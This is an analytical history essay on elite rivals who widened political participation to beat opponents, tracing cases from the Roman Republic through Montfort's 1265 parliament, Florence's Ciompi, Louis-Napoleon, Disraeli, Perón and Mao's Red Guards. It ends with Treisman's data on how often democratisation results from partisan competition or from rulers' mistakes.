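The Senate responded to Gaius by having another tribune, Marcus Livius Drusus, offer the people more than he had. Gaius had proposed two colonies of respectable citizens. Drusus proposed twelve, each with 3,000 poor settlers. Gaius charged rent on the land he distributed, and Drusus offered to abolish it. Gaius wanted to give the vote to the Latins, Rome's closest allies, and Drusus offered them protection from flogging during military service. Drusus told the crowds that the Senate supported his proposals. He left others to manage the colonies and the money, whereas Gaius had kept most such jobs for himself. Plutarch thought the Senate objected more to Gaius himself than to his measures.

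The Senate lost little in this bidding war, because it could go back on the deal later. After Gaius's death, Appian wrote, a new law let settlers sell their plots, and the rich bought them or took them by force. Further laws ended the distribution of land and then the rent that had replaced it. Appian also mentioned that in 91 BC Drusus's son was founding colonies, possibly his father's, that the Romans had approved long before but never settled.

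Gaius also had trouble keeping his supporters together. He wanted to give Italian allies the vote, and they came to Rome in large numbers to back him. When the consul Fannius ordered all non-Romans out of the city, Gaius promised to protect any who stayed. Gaius then walked past while Fannius's officers dragged away one of his friends.

After Gaius Gracchus failed to win a third term as tribune, his enemies began to repeal his laws. His supporters killed a man in the crowd, whom Plutarch calls a servant of the consul Opimius, and the Senate told Opimius to save the state. Gaius's party offered slaves their freedom, but none joined. Cretan archers broke up his followers on the Aventine hill. Bystanders urged Gaius on as he fled, but nobody would lend him a horse. Plutarch put the number of dead at 3,000.

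The knights kept control of the juries for most of the next forty years, and Appian thought this left them with the power and the Senate with only the honour. Unlike the poor settlers, the knights were rich enough and few enough to act together to defend what Gaius had given them.

### Saturninus and a divided public

Lucius Appuleius Saturninus was an enemy of Quintus Metellus, a leading senator who had tried to expel him from the Senate for disgraceful conduct. Gaius Marius, a general who was consul for the sixth time in 100 BC, also disliked Metellus, and Appian described how Marius and Saturninus helped each other.

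As tribune that year, Saturninus proposed to distribute land in Gaul and give Italian allies the larger share. The urban plebs disliked this, so he called in countrymen who had served under Marius. The two crowds fought with clubs. The countrymen won, and the law passed. It required senators to swear to obey it. Marius said in public that he would never swear, waited for Metellus to say the same, and then took the oath. Metellus kept his word and went into exile.

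Saturninus's success did not last. He and his ally Glaucia feared that Glaucia would lose the next election for consul, so they sent men who beat a rival candidate to death. The Senate declared them public enemies, and Marius reluctantly armed men against them. They surrendered, hoping he would protect them. He shut them in the senate house, where a crowd tore tiles off the roof and stoned them to death. Saturninus had set one part of "the people" against another, and then lost the support of Marius, the senator on whom he and the countrymen both depended.

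### Citizenship for the Italians

Rome's Italian allies fought in its wars but could not vote in Rome. In 125 BC the consul Fulvius Flaccus proposed making them citizens, partly so that they would stop resisting land distribution. According to *Spiral of violence*, a modern history of the period from 104 to 80 BC, some senators saw that reform was necessary, but jealousy among senators and prejudice among voters prevented it. The voters also had reason to object because each new citizen would make their votes count for less.

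In 91 BC, after politicians had courted the Italians for more than thirty years, the younger Drusus offered them citizenship as part of a bargain that would also add 300 knights to the Senate and choose juries from the enlarged body. This offended both senators, who feared that the newcomers would form a faction, and knights, who feared losing the courts. An assassin killed Drusus, and the Italians rebelled. The Senate granted citizenship only after the war began, first to the allies who had stayed loyal and soon to most of the others.

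Even after the Italians became citizens, the old citizens limited the power of their votes. Appian wrote that the Romans kept the Italians out of the 35 existing tribes, which each voted as a block, and put them in ten new tribes that voted last. With 45 tribes, 23 made a majority, so the old tribes could settle a question before the Italians voted. The Italians therefore gained little power in the assembly, and the next ambitious politician could offer them more.

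That politician was Marius, now an old man, who wanted the consul Sulla's command in a profitable war against King Mithridates of Pontus. In 88 BC the tribune Publius Sulpicius proposed spreading the Italians among the old tribes, where they would far outnumber the existing voters. Marius said nothing about his own interest, but Appian thought he expected to use the Italians as servants in whatever he attempted. Old and new citizens fought in the streets, and Sulpicius's men drew daggers on the consuls. His law passed, and the command went to Marius.

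### Soldiers in place of voters

Sulla went to his army. According to Appian, the soldiers wanted plunder from the war and worried that Marius would take other troops instead. They told Sulla to lead them to Rome, and he set out with six legions. All but one of his senior officers deserted him rather than march on their own country. Marius offered slaves freedom if they would fight, but none came forward. Sulla took the city, and his men hunted down Sulpicius and killed him.

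The voters had given Marius the command, but they could not make Sulla accept their decision, because his soldiers could reverse it. The soldiers asked for plunder rather than power. Sulla and his fellow consul then proposed that no bill should go to the people without the Senate's prior approval. They also moved voting into the centuries, blocks of citizens in which the rich had more weight, and cut back the tribunes' powers. A member of the ruling circle could narrow political power by courting soldiers, because he could reward them without giving anyone a vote.

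As consul in 87 BC, Lucius Cornelius Cinna took up the new Italian citizens' demand for places in the old voting tribes, and people supposed that he had been paid 300 talents to do it. His fellow consul Octavius sided with the old citizens and drove him out of the Forum, and the Senate removed him from office. Cinna went to the army at Capua, laid aside the symbols of his rank and wept. He needed the soldiers to fight for him, but he also appealed to them as voters. He told them that the people had elected him and the Senate had removed him without their consent, so their votes would mean nothing unless they stood by him. The soldiers swore to follow him.

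Italian towns gave Cinna money and men. Marius returned from exile and raised 6,000 Etruscans by promising to support them on the issue of voting. The Samnites, who were still at war with Rome, sided with Marius. Appian wrote that the government's general, Metellus, refused their terms and that Marius then accepted all of them.

Slaves seem to have judged offers of freedom partly by who was likely to win. None had answered Cinna's offer as he ran from the Forum, but many did when he returned with an army and Rome was short of food. After the Senate let Cinna and Marius into the city, the two men killed Octavius and many other opponents. According to Appian, Cinna later sent Gallic troops to kill the slaves he had freed, who were looting and murdering. The Italians obtained places in the old tribes in the following years, and Sulla let them keep those places when he returned from the east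 and won a second civil war.

### Clodius and Caesar

Publius Clodius built an organisation that could bring people out whenever he needed them, which Gaius Gracchus had lacked. Clodius was a patrician, and only plebeians could be tribunes, so he arranged for a plebeian to adopt him. As tribune in 58 BC, he made the grain ration free and legalised neighbourhood and trade associations, many of which the Senate had banned six years earlier. He used these groups to assemble crowds, which helped him drive the orator Cicero into exile and for a time made the Forum unsafe for Pompey, Rome's leading general.

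Clodius's rivals copied him. Pompey took charge of the grain supply in 57 BC, and a politician named Milo raised gangs of his own. Milo's men killed Clodius in January 52. Morstein-Marx's *Mass Oratory and Political Power in the Late Roman Republic* describes how speeches over the corpse roused the crowd, which then needed little prompting from one of Clodius's followers, the scribe Sextus Cloelius, to burn the body inside the senate house. The building burned with it. The Senate asked Pompey to restore order, and he did so with troops. Clodius's organisation was strong enough to frighten senators but not to resist soldiers.

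Julius Caesar used the votes of the popular assembly to gain an army. When he was consul in 59 BC, the Senate resisted his bill to give land to Pompey's veterans and poor citizens, so he took it to the assembly, where his supporters drove the other consul from the Forum. The assembly also gave him a five-year command on the border of Gaul. When his opponents tried to end his command in 49 BC, he invaded Italy with soldiers who had served under him for years.

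As ruler, Caesar extended citizenship to the free population north of the Po. He also cut the number of people receiving free grain from 320,000 to 150,000 and dissolved most of the associations that Clodius had used, knowing how useful they could be to a rival. Senators stabbed him to death in 44 BC.

### Were the populares a party?

Romans sometimes called politicians who worked through the people *populares* and their opponents *optimates*, meaning "the best men". In the 1850s, the German historian Theodor Mommsen treated these as two parties, rather like the liberals and conservatives of his own day. Few historians now agree, because Roman candidates relied on their personal reputations instead of a party programme, and alliances changed from one issue to the next.

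Christian Meier treated the *popularis* approach as a method for senators who could not get their way in the Senate. They used the assembly to overrule it, and to win the vote they had to offer something voters wanted. Meier's account fits Sulpicius, whose law did little for the poor and angered most existing voters. T. P. Wiseman argued instead that *populares* and their opponents held incompatible views of what the republic was. The secret ballot gives his view some support, because it made voters harder for any politician to control, including the one who proposed it.

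The labels do not describe these men's actions very well. Henrik Mouritsen pointed out that Cato, supposedly a model *optimas*, enlarged the grain ration, and that Sulla probably redistributed more Italian land than any other Roman. The *optimates* were also not simply the Senate's majority. In December 50 BC, the Senate voted 370 to 22 for a compromise with Caesar that his hard-line opponents rejected. Morstein-Marx found that speakers on both sides claimed to defend the people's interests, so listeners had to judge whether a speaker meant what he said.

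Meier's explanation is enough to account for why senators who were losing in the Senate turned to the people, whether or not they were cynics. A sincere reformer with a minority in the Senate would also have gone to the assembly, and historians know too little about these men's private thoughts to tell the sincere reformers from the cynics.

### Did the poorer plebs take part?

Historians used to think that aristocrats controlled enough voters through patronage, their hold over poorer dependants, to decide most results in advance. John North called this the "frozen waste" theory, according to a 2005 review of *Mass Oratory and Political Power in the Late Roman Republic*. Fergus Millar attacked it in the 1980s, arguing that the people's power to pass laws was real and that politicians had to persuade them in public. Alexander Yakobson wrote in *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform*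 that historians still debated whether the people had real power and, if so, how much and over what.

According to the review *Plebs and Politics in Late Republican Rome* (2001), Mouritsen rejected the idea that senators controlled poor men's votes through patronage, but he also challenged the democratic interpretation. In his view, few poor men came to the assemblies. Attending meant losing a day's work, and the meeting places could hold only a small fraction of the citizens. He thought most of the usual audience had money and leisure, whereas Meier had imagined shopkeepers and craftsmen from around the Forum.

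If Mouritsen is right, a politician who claimed the people's support may have had only a few thousand men behind him. That would help explain how Drusus weakened Gaius's following so quickly and how Saturninus outnumbered the city voters with veterans. But turnout varied a lot. Plutarch wrote that so many people came in from the country for Gaius's first election that some called out their votes from the rooftops. Free grain also went to far more people than could fit into a voting place, so politicians probably wanted the goodwill of people who seldom voted, if only to avoid riots.

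Mouritsen later gave popular approval a larger role. In *Henrik Mouritsen, Politics in the Roman Republic*, Rosemary Moore (2018) summarised his argument that the elite's reputation depended on the people's approval, even if only symbolically. If so, a cheering crowd could help a senator against his peers even when there was no vote.

### From the assemblies to the emperors

A century of these contests gave ordinary people some lasting benefits. Free men throughout Italy became citizens, and the grain ration continued after the republic fell. Some of the poor received land, although in the republic's last decades it went mainly to veterans, because their generals could not safely disappoint them. Most of the leaders who had courted the people were killed. Opponents killed both Gracchi, Saturninus, Sulpicius, Clodius and Caesar, and Cinna's own soldiers killed him in 84 BC.

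Caesar's heir Augustus had defeated his last rival by 30 BC. He kept up the grain ration for about 200,000 people and took the powers of a tribune for life without holding the office. These powers made him the people's official protector and let him veto any tribune who tried to use the people against him. The assemblies still met, but they elected the candidates he recommended. In AD 14 his successor, Tiberius, transferred the choice of magistrates to the Senate. The people complained but did not resist. An emperor still had to keep the city fed, but no senator could defeat him by winning a vote, so nobody had much reason to offer the voters anything.

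## How did later rulers and rebels raise excluded groups?

A Roman politician who was losing in the Senate could turn to assemblies that had met for centuries. Later rulers often had to create their own ways to involve excluded groups, by summoning people to a meeting, changing the voting law or encouraging crowds to attack the rulers' colleagues.

### Simon de Montfort and the parliament of 1265

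Simon de Montfort, earl of Leicester and brother-in-law of King Henry III of England, led barons who wanted a council to control the king. In May 1264 he defeated Henry at Lewes, captured him and his heir Edward, and began to govern in Henry's name. But according to *Simon de Montfort's 1265 Parliament* (2015), many powerful nobles were hostile to him, royal officials still held key castles, and the queen was free in France. When Montfort called a parliament for January 1265, he summoned 120 churchmen and only 23 nobles.

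He also summoned people of lower rank. The National Archives' *List of people summoned to the 1265 Parliament* translates the orders, which required every sheriff to send two knights from his county, and York, Lincoln and other towns to send two citizens each. Knights were landowners below the great lords, and they did much of the work of local government. The Cinque Ports, a group of Channel ports with special duties to the crown, also sent representatives. Peasants, who made up most of the population, had no part in this.

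Sophie Ambler, writing for the Magna Carta Project (2014), explained that Montfort needed the churchmen at his parliament to give his government moral authority, and the knights and townsmen to carry out its orders locally and defend it if the royalists came back. He did not ask them for money, whereas earlier kings who called knights to parliament had generally wanted their consent to a tax.

In return, Montfort offered government bound by law. Henry swore to observe Magna Carta and the new constitution, and nine bishops excommunicated in advance anyone who broke them. The government sent copies to every county, where officials were to read them aloud at least twice a year. It also gave all subjects permission to rise against the king if he broke his oath. But none of this let knights or townsmen choose the council that ruled in Henry's name.

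Asaji (2021), in *A Reflection of Simon de Montfort's Parliament of 1265*, argued that the knights and townsmen attended only as observers. The knights of Yorkshire left for home in mid-February, while the lords and bishops stayed to settle the terms of Edward's release. A royal letter of 8 March credited the constitution to the king, prelates, earls and barons, without mentioning knights. Montfort then planned another parliament for June, and his summons named no knights or townsmen. However, the orders to the counties and towns for the earlier parliament followed the same form as the letters to the bishops, who were to debate and give advice. Nobody recorded the debates, so the knights may have spoken. But if Montfort had come to see these people as a constituency, it is hard to explain why he left them out of the June summons, when his position was getting worse and he needed friends more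 than in January.

Historians also disagree about why Montfort fought the king. Maddicott (2016), in *Who Was Simon de Montfort, Earl of Leicester?*, argued that he opposed Henry mainly out of personal grievance, not constitutional principle. Montfort thought the king owed his wife a vast sum, and he wanted lands that his sons could inherit. Anthony Gross, who reviewed Maddicott's earlier biography for Times Higher Education, concluded from it that Montfort's ideals usually coincided with his material interests. He was fanatically devoted to the oath he had sworn in 1258 to uphold reform. *Ugolino of the Gherardesca and the 'Enigma' of Simon de Montfort* (2024) questions whether his ideals and self-interest were much of a contradiction, since modern readers may be judging a thirteenth-century nobleman by their own standards. There is less doubt about why he invited the townsmen. *Simon de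 Montfort and All This Parliament Business* attributes it to his loss of most of the barons, an explanation consistent with greed, devotion or both.

The parliament did not save Montfort. Ambler found that he was the only earl on the witness list for the confirmation of Magna Carta in March. Nine earls had witnessed the 1225 version. The earl of Gloucester, until then his main ally, had quarrelled with him and joined the hostile lords on the Welsh border. Gloucester's brother, who was guarding Edward, helped him escape. In August Edward's army killed Montfort at Evesham. Knights and townsmen could make his government look more lawful, but they could not replace the castles and armed followings of the great lords.

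Knights and townsmen kept their place in parliament because later kings wanted their money. Maddicott pointed out that counties first sent elected knights in 1254, to consider a tax. Montfort later added townsmen. Edward I and his successors needed taxes for their wars, and according to UK Parliament, each request gave parliament a chance to ask for a favour in return. Every parliament since January 1327 has included representatives of the people.

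### Salvestro de' Medici and the Ciompi

In fourteenth-century Florence, a man had to belong to a guild to hold office. Bankers, merchants and cloth manufacturers ran the greater guilds, and shopkeepers and craftsmen had lesser ones with a smaller share of the posts. The Guelf Party, an association dominated by old families, could reduce that share by "admonishing" men as supposed enemies of the pope, which barred them from office. In the 1370s it did this to more and more of its opponents.

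Salvestro de' Medici came from the same class as the Party's leaders but opposed them. Florence filled its highest offices by lot, and in the early summer of 1378 Salvestro drew a two-month term as Gonfaloniere of Justice, the head of the government. He proposed reviving old laws against the nobles and letting admonished men back into office. His colleagues blocked him. According to Niccolò Machiavelli's *Florentine Histories*, finished in the 1520s, Salvestro then went to a larger council, complained that he could do no good in office, and said he would resign. One of his allies shouted to the people from a window. The guilds came out armed, crowds burned the houses of the Party's leaders, and the proposals passed.

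The guildsmen Salvestro had appealed to already had some share in government, but the wool workers, known as the Ciompi, had none. They could not form a guild, and their employers' guild could punish them. Salvestro had offered them nothing, but many of them had joined in the burning and now feared punishment. In July they stormed the government palace and made a wool carder, Michele di Lando, Gonfaloniere. The new government created three more guilds, one each for the dyers, the doublet makers and the mass of poorer workers, so that almost every working man belonged to a guild.

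Salvestro was one of 64 citizens who became knights during the rising, and di Lando soon gave him the rents from the shops on the Ponte Vecchio. The workers began to suspect that di Lando favoured richer men, and at the end of August they gathered behind their own committee. Di Lando and the other guilds attacked and dispersed them. The poorest workers lost their guild about six weeks after gaining it. Salvestro remained one of the most powerful men in Florence until 1382, when the old oligarchs returned, drove him out of power and abolished the other two new guilds.

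Machiavelli concluded that nobody should start a change in a city believing he can stop it where he likes. He was writing 140 years later for a Medici patron, which may be why Salvestro seems surprised by the results in his account. Still, Salvestro had already won his fight with the Guelf Party in June, and the July rising brought him little beyond a title and some rents. He had needed a crowd for a few days, but the guildsmen he called out could not stop the people below them from rising too.

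### Louis-Napoleon and the French voters

Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, became president of France in December 1848 with about three quarters of the vote. The constitution gave him a four-year term and barred him from standing again immediately. Amending it required three quarters of the votes in the National Assembly, where monarchists had a majority and wanted a king of their own. In July 1851, deputies voted 446 to 278 for a revision, well short of the three quarters needed.

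Louis-Napoleon had a better issue in the voting law. In May 1850, after socialists won several by-elections, the Assembly had restricted the vote to men who could prove three years' residence in one place. This mainly excluded workers who moved to find jobs. Historians usually estimate that the law removed about three million of nearly ten million voters, or around 30 per cent. Llavador and Oxoby gave a much higher figure of 62 per cent, which is close to the loss in Paris alone. Louis-Napoleon's own ministers had introduced the law, but in the autumn of 1851 he asked the Assembly to repeal it. The deputies refused by seven votes.

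On 2 December 1851, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's troops occupied Paris and arrested leading deputies. Posters announced that he had dissolved the Assembly and restored universal male suffrage. Soldiers and police then put down risings in Paris and the provinces, arresting more than 20,000 people. He wanted voters to approve a coup that the army had already carried out. Later that month, 7.5 million men voted to let him write a new constitution, and fewer than 650,000 voted against.

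The authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote "no" had to bring his own. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many Frenchmen supported the coup. The election of 1848 is a better guide to Louis-Napoleon's popularity, since he won it against serious opponents while he was out of office. Karl Marx thought much of this support came from peasants with small farms, who were too scattered to organise themselves and so looked for a master. If Marx was right, they were convenient supporters for the president, because they could outvote his opponents but could not easily rise up against him.

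The restored vote did not give them much power at first. The elected chamber could not propose laws, and local officials promoted the government's candidates. But Louis-Napoleon, who became Emperor Napoleon III in 1852, had based his claim to rule on popular approval, and he had to keep asking for it. The voters were becoming a constituency whose support he could lose. In the elections of 1869 his opponents won more than three million votes, against over four million for his supporters. He had already begun giving the chamber more power, and in May 1870 he asked the voters to endorse his reforms; 1.5 million voted "no".

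Prussia's victory in 1870 ended the empire, but the republic that replaced it kept universal male suffrage. The men who had lost the vote in 1850 therefore got it back permanently, even though Louis-Napoleon had restored it for a single purpose. Women did not gain the vote until 1944.

### Disraeli and the Second Reform Act

The British Conservatives had not won a majority since 1841. They took office in 1866 only because the Liberals had split over their own reform bill. They governed as a minority, with Lord Derby as prime minister and Benjamin Disraeli leading in the House of Commons. Disraeli had to keep the Liberals divided to stay in office.

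The act of 1867 increased the electorate of England and Wales from a little over one million to about two million, or from one adult man in five to roughly one in three. Disraeli had not planned so large an increase. His first version of the bill would have given the vote to householders in the towns only if they paid their local property tax in person and had lived there for two years, and it would have given some richer men a second vote. Radical Liberals attacked these restrictions, and he dropped them one by one in return for votes against William Gladstone, who led the Liberals in the Commons. Three ministers resigned in March over how far the bill was going.

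The largest concession came in May. Many tenants could not vote because they paid the tax through their landlords as part of the rent. Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a little-known Liberal, proposed ending that arrangement so that they would pay in person and qualify. Disraeli accepted at once, without consulting the cabinet, and so made several hundred thousand more men eligible.

Historians have offered several reasons for this. Royden Harrison emphasised pressure from public protest. On 6 May the Reform League, which campaigned for the vote, held a huge meeting in Hyde Park that the government had forbidden, and the home secretary had to resign. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days later. Maurice Cowling, in *1867: Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967), explained the act mainly by manoeuvres inside parliament. The amendment suited Disraeli because it did not come from Gladstone,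 and accepting it let him keep the radicals' support. Gertrude Himmelfarb argued that Conservatives were willing to be bold because they believed ordinary Englishmen naturally deferred to their betters, whereas Liberals worried about whether each man was fit to vote.

Disraeli's explanation supports both Harrison and Cowling. The day after accepting the amendment, he wrote to a colleague that it would end the agitation and finish off Gladstone. Himmelfarb's argument helps to explain why Disraeli's party followed him, but not why the original bill contained restrictions, which make little sense if Conservatives already trusted the people they were letting in. Unrest seems to have made it dangerous to pass nothing, but it explains less well why Disraeli refused amendments from Gladstone and then accepted a more sweeping one from somebody else. He was also more careful with the counties, where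 his party was strong, as the partisan-competition model predicts.

The reform bill gave Disraeli what he most needed, control of his party, and he became prime minister when Derby retired in February 1868. The enlarged electorate gave the Liberals 387 seats and the Conservatives 271 later that year, and Disraeli did not win a majority until 1874. Both parties now had to please urban workers, and in 1875 his government legalised peaceful picketing and stopped employers from having workers jailed for breaking a contract.

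The householders who gained the vote in 1867 kept it, and others gained it the same way, as party leaders competed for support. Gladstone's government introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and extended the householders' vote to the counties in 1884. MPs rejected a proposal by the philosopher John Stuart Mill to include women in the act of 1867 by 196 votes to 73. No party leader expected women's votes to help him beat a rival, so Mill could argue only that including women was fair.

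### Perón and the Argentine unions

Argentine men gained the vote in 1912, but in the 1930s conservative governments decided elections by fraud. In June 1943 a group of army officers took power. One of them, Colonel Juan Perón, asked to head the labour department, which seemed a minor post. Domingo Mercante, an officer who worked with him and a railwayman's son, introduced him to union leaders.

Perón was one of several ambitious colonels at this point and was not losing to anyone. He used his office to win supporters the others did not have. He set up labour courts, extended pensions, gave farm labourers legal protection for the first time and made employers sign agreements with unions. Unions that cooperated with him grew, while the police harassed those led by Communists. By mid-1944 he was also minister of war and vice-president.

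His success with the workers helped provoke the attack against him. Employers' associations protested publicly in June 1945, a vast opposition march filled Buenos Aires in September, and many officers came to think he was endangering the whole regime. On 9 October the garrison outside the capital, under General Eduardo Ávalos, forced him to resign. He was allowed a farewell speech, in which he told a crowd of workers about a decree raising their wages. A few days later his colleagues imprisoned him on an island in the River Plate.

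Employers began telling workers that they could ask Perón for their holiday pay. The main union federation, the CGT, voted 16 to 11 for a general strike, but the resolution did not name Perón. Many workers did not wait for the strike, and on 17 October they left the factories and meatpacking plants, crossed into the centre of Buenos Aires and filled the square in front of the presidential palace. Ávalos was unwilling to order his soldiers to fire on them. That night the government brought Perón to the palace balcony to send the crowd home. Four months later he won the presidency in a clean election with about 54 per cent of the vote.

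The sociologist Gino Germani thought Perón's followers were mainly recent migrants from the countryside who had no experience of unions and attached themselves to a leader. Miguel Murmis and Juan Carlos Portantiero replied in 1971 that established unions had made a sensible bargain with a minister who could deliver what they had demanded for years. The narrow vote in the CGT supports their view, because it shows that union leaders weighed the risks. Union organisation also mattered on 17 October, since people without any organisation could hardly have stopped so many workplaces that morning. The march did, however, go beyond what the CGT had ordered.

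Once he was president, Perón did not want allies who could refuse him, so he ordered the Labour Party, which union leaders had founded to support his campaign, to dissolve. One of those leaders, the meatpacker Cipriano Reyes, tried to keep it going and spent seven years in prison. Workers fared better than their independent leaders, and union membership rose from about half a million in 1945 to about two million in 1950. After the army overthrew Perón in 1955, the generals banned his party but could not ignore its supporters for long. When the Peronist textile worker Andrés Framini was elected governor of Buenos Aires province in 1962, they had the result annulled, but eleven years later they let Perón return.

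### Mao and the Red Guards

Mao Zedong was still chairman of the Chinese Communist Party in 1966, but others had been running the country day to day. His Great Leap Forward had led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping, the party's general secretary, had handled much of the recovery. Some historians have said Mao's colleagues had pushed him aside. Frederick Teiwes argued that none of them ever seriously challenged his authority, and Liu's rapid fall suggests Teiwes was right. But Mao had seen the Soviet leaders denounce Stalin after his death, and he feared his own successors would do the same to him. He was also too weak within the party machine to make it attack itself.

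In June 1966 Liu and Deng sent teams of officials into the universities to control student protests. Mao had the teams withdrawn. On 5 August he wrote a short text urging people to "bombard the headquarters", meaning the leadership of his own party. Students across the country formed groups called Red Guards, which eventually had more than 11 million members. Mao appeared before them at enormous rallies in Beijing. The Red Guards could travel free by train, and the police had orders not to interfere with them.

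This allowed the students to attack people in authority but gave them no share in power. They gave Mao a force outside the party that could humiliate any official. They dragged local leaders before crowds, searched houses and beat many people to death. Liu lost all his posts and died in custody in 1969.

Like Saturninus in Rome, Mao found that the outsiders were not a single group. Many of the first Red Guards were the children of officials, and they lost enthusiasm when their parents came under attack. Rival "rebel" groups recruited workers with grievances and students from less favoured families. Some of these workers were on temporary contracts, without the secure jobs and benefits of permanent staff. They wanted more than a change of officials, and organised nationally to demand equal treatment. Mao's allies encouraged them in December 1966, but within two months the central leadership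 had condemned such demands as selfish and banned their organisation.

By the summer of 1967 factions were fighting each other with army weapons. In Wuhan, two alliances of about half a million people each fought for control of the city. The local commander's troops backed the more conservative side and seized an envoy whom Mao had sent to settle the dispute. Mao, who was staying in the city, had to leave by air. A year later he sent teams of workers and soldiers to take control of the universities and told the student leaders that their time was over. The government then sent millions of young people to live in villages, about 17 million over the life of the policy. Andrew Walder, who collected figures from local histories, found that soldiers and officials restoring order killed far more people than the rebels did.

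A few of the outsiders rose very high, including Wang Hongwen, a former Shanghai cotton mill worker who became a vice-chairman of the party in 1973. The police arrested him a month after Mao died in 1976. The others made no lasting gains. The 1975 constitution included a right to put up the handwritten wall posters that students had used against officials, but Deng's government removed that right in 1980. Mao could dismiss the Red Guards because most of the army had stayed loyal to him throughout. Perón could not fall back on the army in October 1945, because it had imprisoned him.

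### What each group supplied and kept

These cases are famous because somebody did appeal to outsiders, so we can't use them to estimate how often losing rulers do so. None of the six groups gave its patron much money at the time.

| Outsiders | What they mainly supplied | Did they gain lasting rights? |
|---|---|---|
| English knights and townsmen, 1265 | Legitimacy and help in local government | Not from Montfort. They had a regular place in parliament by 1327, after later kings needed their taxes |
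| Florentine guildsmen and wool workers, 1378 | Bodies in the street | No. The poorest workers' guild lasted about six weeks and the other two new guilds until 1382 |
| French male voters, 1851 | Votes, and through them legitimacy | Yes. The vote outlasted the emperor |
| British urban workers, 1867 | Votes, at first mostly for Disraeli's opponents | Yes |
| Argentine workers, 1945 | Bodies in the street, then votes | Partly. Unions and labour laws survived, but Perón dissolved the workers' own party |
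| Chinese students and rebel workers, 1966 | Bodies in the street | No |

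## How often does elite rivalry widen political power?

Perón's appeal to Argentine workers is famous because the workers turned out for him. Rulers whose appeals fail are usually less well remembered, so the well-known cases make appeals seem more successful than they are in general. Rivals who never made such an appeal, such as Metellus and Liu Shaoqi, are even easier to overlook.

Suppose political power widened on 200 occasions, 10 of them because a ruler appealed for help against a rival. Such appeals then explain 5 per cent of the cases. If rulers made 20 appeals altogether, half of them widened power, but if they made 1,000, only 1 per cent did. Most researchers have started from cases where power widened, so they can estimate the share of cases that appeals explain, but not how often an appeal widens power.

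### Two centuries of democratisation

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every democratisation he could identify between 1800 and 2015. He began with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a country to cross a threshold, such as free elections in which at least half of men can vote. Others require only a large rise within three years on a scale running from autocracy to democracy. He dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform that coincided with them, which left 270.

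Treisman wrote a summary of each episode based on histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He compared it with five theories in which rulers choose to share power, and scored the fit of each from 1 ("very probably no") to 5 ("very probably yes"). For partisan competition, he asked whether the incumbents who carried out the reform expected it to win support for their party. The table shows the percentage of episodes he scored 4 or 5, given as a range because it varies with the definition of democratisation.

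| Explanation | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A party widened the vote to gain support against a rival | 3–8% | 5% |
| Rulers gave the poor a share in power to prevent a revolution | 4–6% | 5% |
| Rulers wanted citizens to fight for them | 4–8% | 5% |
| Reformers wanted to reduce patronage | 1–2% | 2% |
| Deadlocked groups reached a compromise | 12–24% | 16% |
| At least one of these five | 22–39% | 29% |
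| Mistakes by the incumbents contributed | 67–85% | 74% |

The rows overlap because one reform can have several causes. Treisman counted Britain's Third Reform Act of 1884 as a probable case of partisan competition, since Gladstone's colleague Joseph Chamberlain believed that giving rural householders the vote would give the Liberals a majority. Treisman also counted it as a probable response to the threat of revolution, since demonstrations in the countryside had alarmed some members of parliament.

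Partisan competition contributed to about one democratisation in twenty, or as many as one in six under the most generous definition with the "maybe" cases included. It was more important in the past. According to Treisman's online appendix, it contributed to an average of 13 per cent of cases up to 1926, 10 per cent from 1927 to 1962 and 3 per cent after that. Under the definition that requires half of men to have the vote, the figure for the earliest period was 38 per cent, or six cases out of sixteen, including the Netherlands in 1897 and Sweden in 1911. Politicians in these countries already competed for seats in parliaments that only some men could vote for, so they could lawfully recruit new supporters by extending the vote. Many later dictatorships let everyone vote in elections that decided nothing, so a faction there could not gain an advantage by adding voters.

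Partisan motives are hard to identify. A research assistant scored 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing Treisman's results. Treisman and the assistant each found partisan competition in two of the 14, but they disagreed on four episodes, more than for any other theory. Politicians also have good reason to describe a reform as just rather than as useful to their party, so Treisman may have missed some cases.

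His question was also narrower than the one about rival rulers in general. He scored Greece in 1974 as "very probably no", partly because its rulers were army officers with no party. His list leaves out reforms that did not change a country's regime enough to meet one of the definitions, and it would also leave out a ruler who used a crowd and then sent it home. For Britain, it includes the reforms of 1832, 1884 and 1918 but not Disraeli's in 1867. For China, it includes only the revolution of 1911–12.

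### Mistakes and deliberate appeals

Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another available option, given the real probabilities at the time. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he gave the example of a ruler choosing between a 20 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of saving the regime. Choosing the 10 per cent is generally a mistake, even though the better option would probably have failed too. A ruler who picks a worse option after reasoning perfectly from false information has still made a mistake, but one who takes the best available gamble and loses has not.

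The French king Louis-Philippe made a mistake in 1848 by refusing to let more people vote. As protests spread through Paris, Adolphe Thiers, whom he had just asked to form a government, begged him to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters, which would have raised the electorate from about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of the population. The king replied that he could not give up his majority. He soon had to flee, and the provisional government that replaced him called an election with nearly universal male suffrage. In up to 49 per cent of Treisman's episodes, democracy similarly came after somebody had forced the incumbents out.

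A ruler can deliberately appeal to outsiders to weaken a rival and still misjudge where this will lead. Mikhail Gorbachev held contested elections in 1989 partly to pressure Communist officials who were obstructing him. According to Treisman, he wanted a reinvigorated Communist Party and an intact Soviet Union, but his reforms created conflicts he could not manage. Treisman found that such concessions, which strengthened the opposition more than the ruler intended, contributed to 8–12 per cent of democratisations.

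Whether an appeal was a mistake also depends on what the ruler wanted. Treisman based his list of mistakes on what it takes to preserve an authoritarian regime, but a losing faction may care more about its own survival. A minister might have a 10 per cent chance of surviving a purge alone and a 40 per cent chance with the help of a crowd that will probably bring down the regime within a few years. Calling out the crowd makes sense if the minister mainly wants to survive. It is a mistake if a smaller promise would have brought out the same crowd, or if the minister would rather lose office than see the regime fall and wrongly believes that the crowd will go home afterwards.

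On average, 19 per cent of democratisation episodes fitted at least one of the five theories of deliberate choice but also followed a mistake by the incumbents. Only 6–15 per cent fitted one of the theories without any such mistake.

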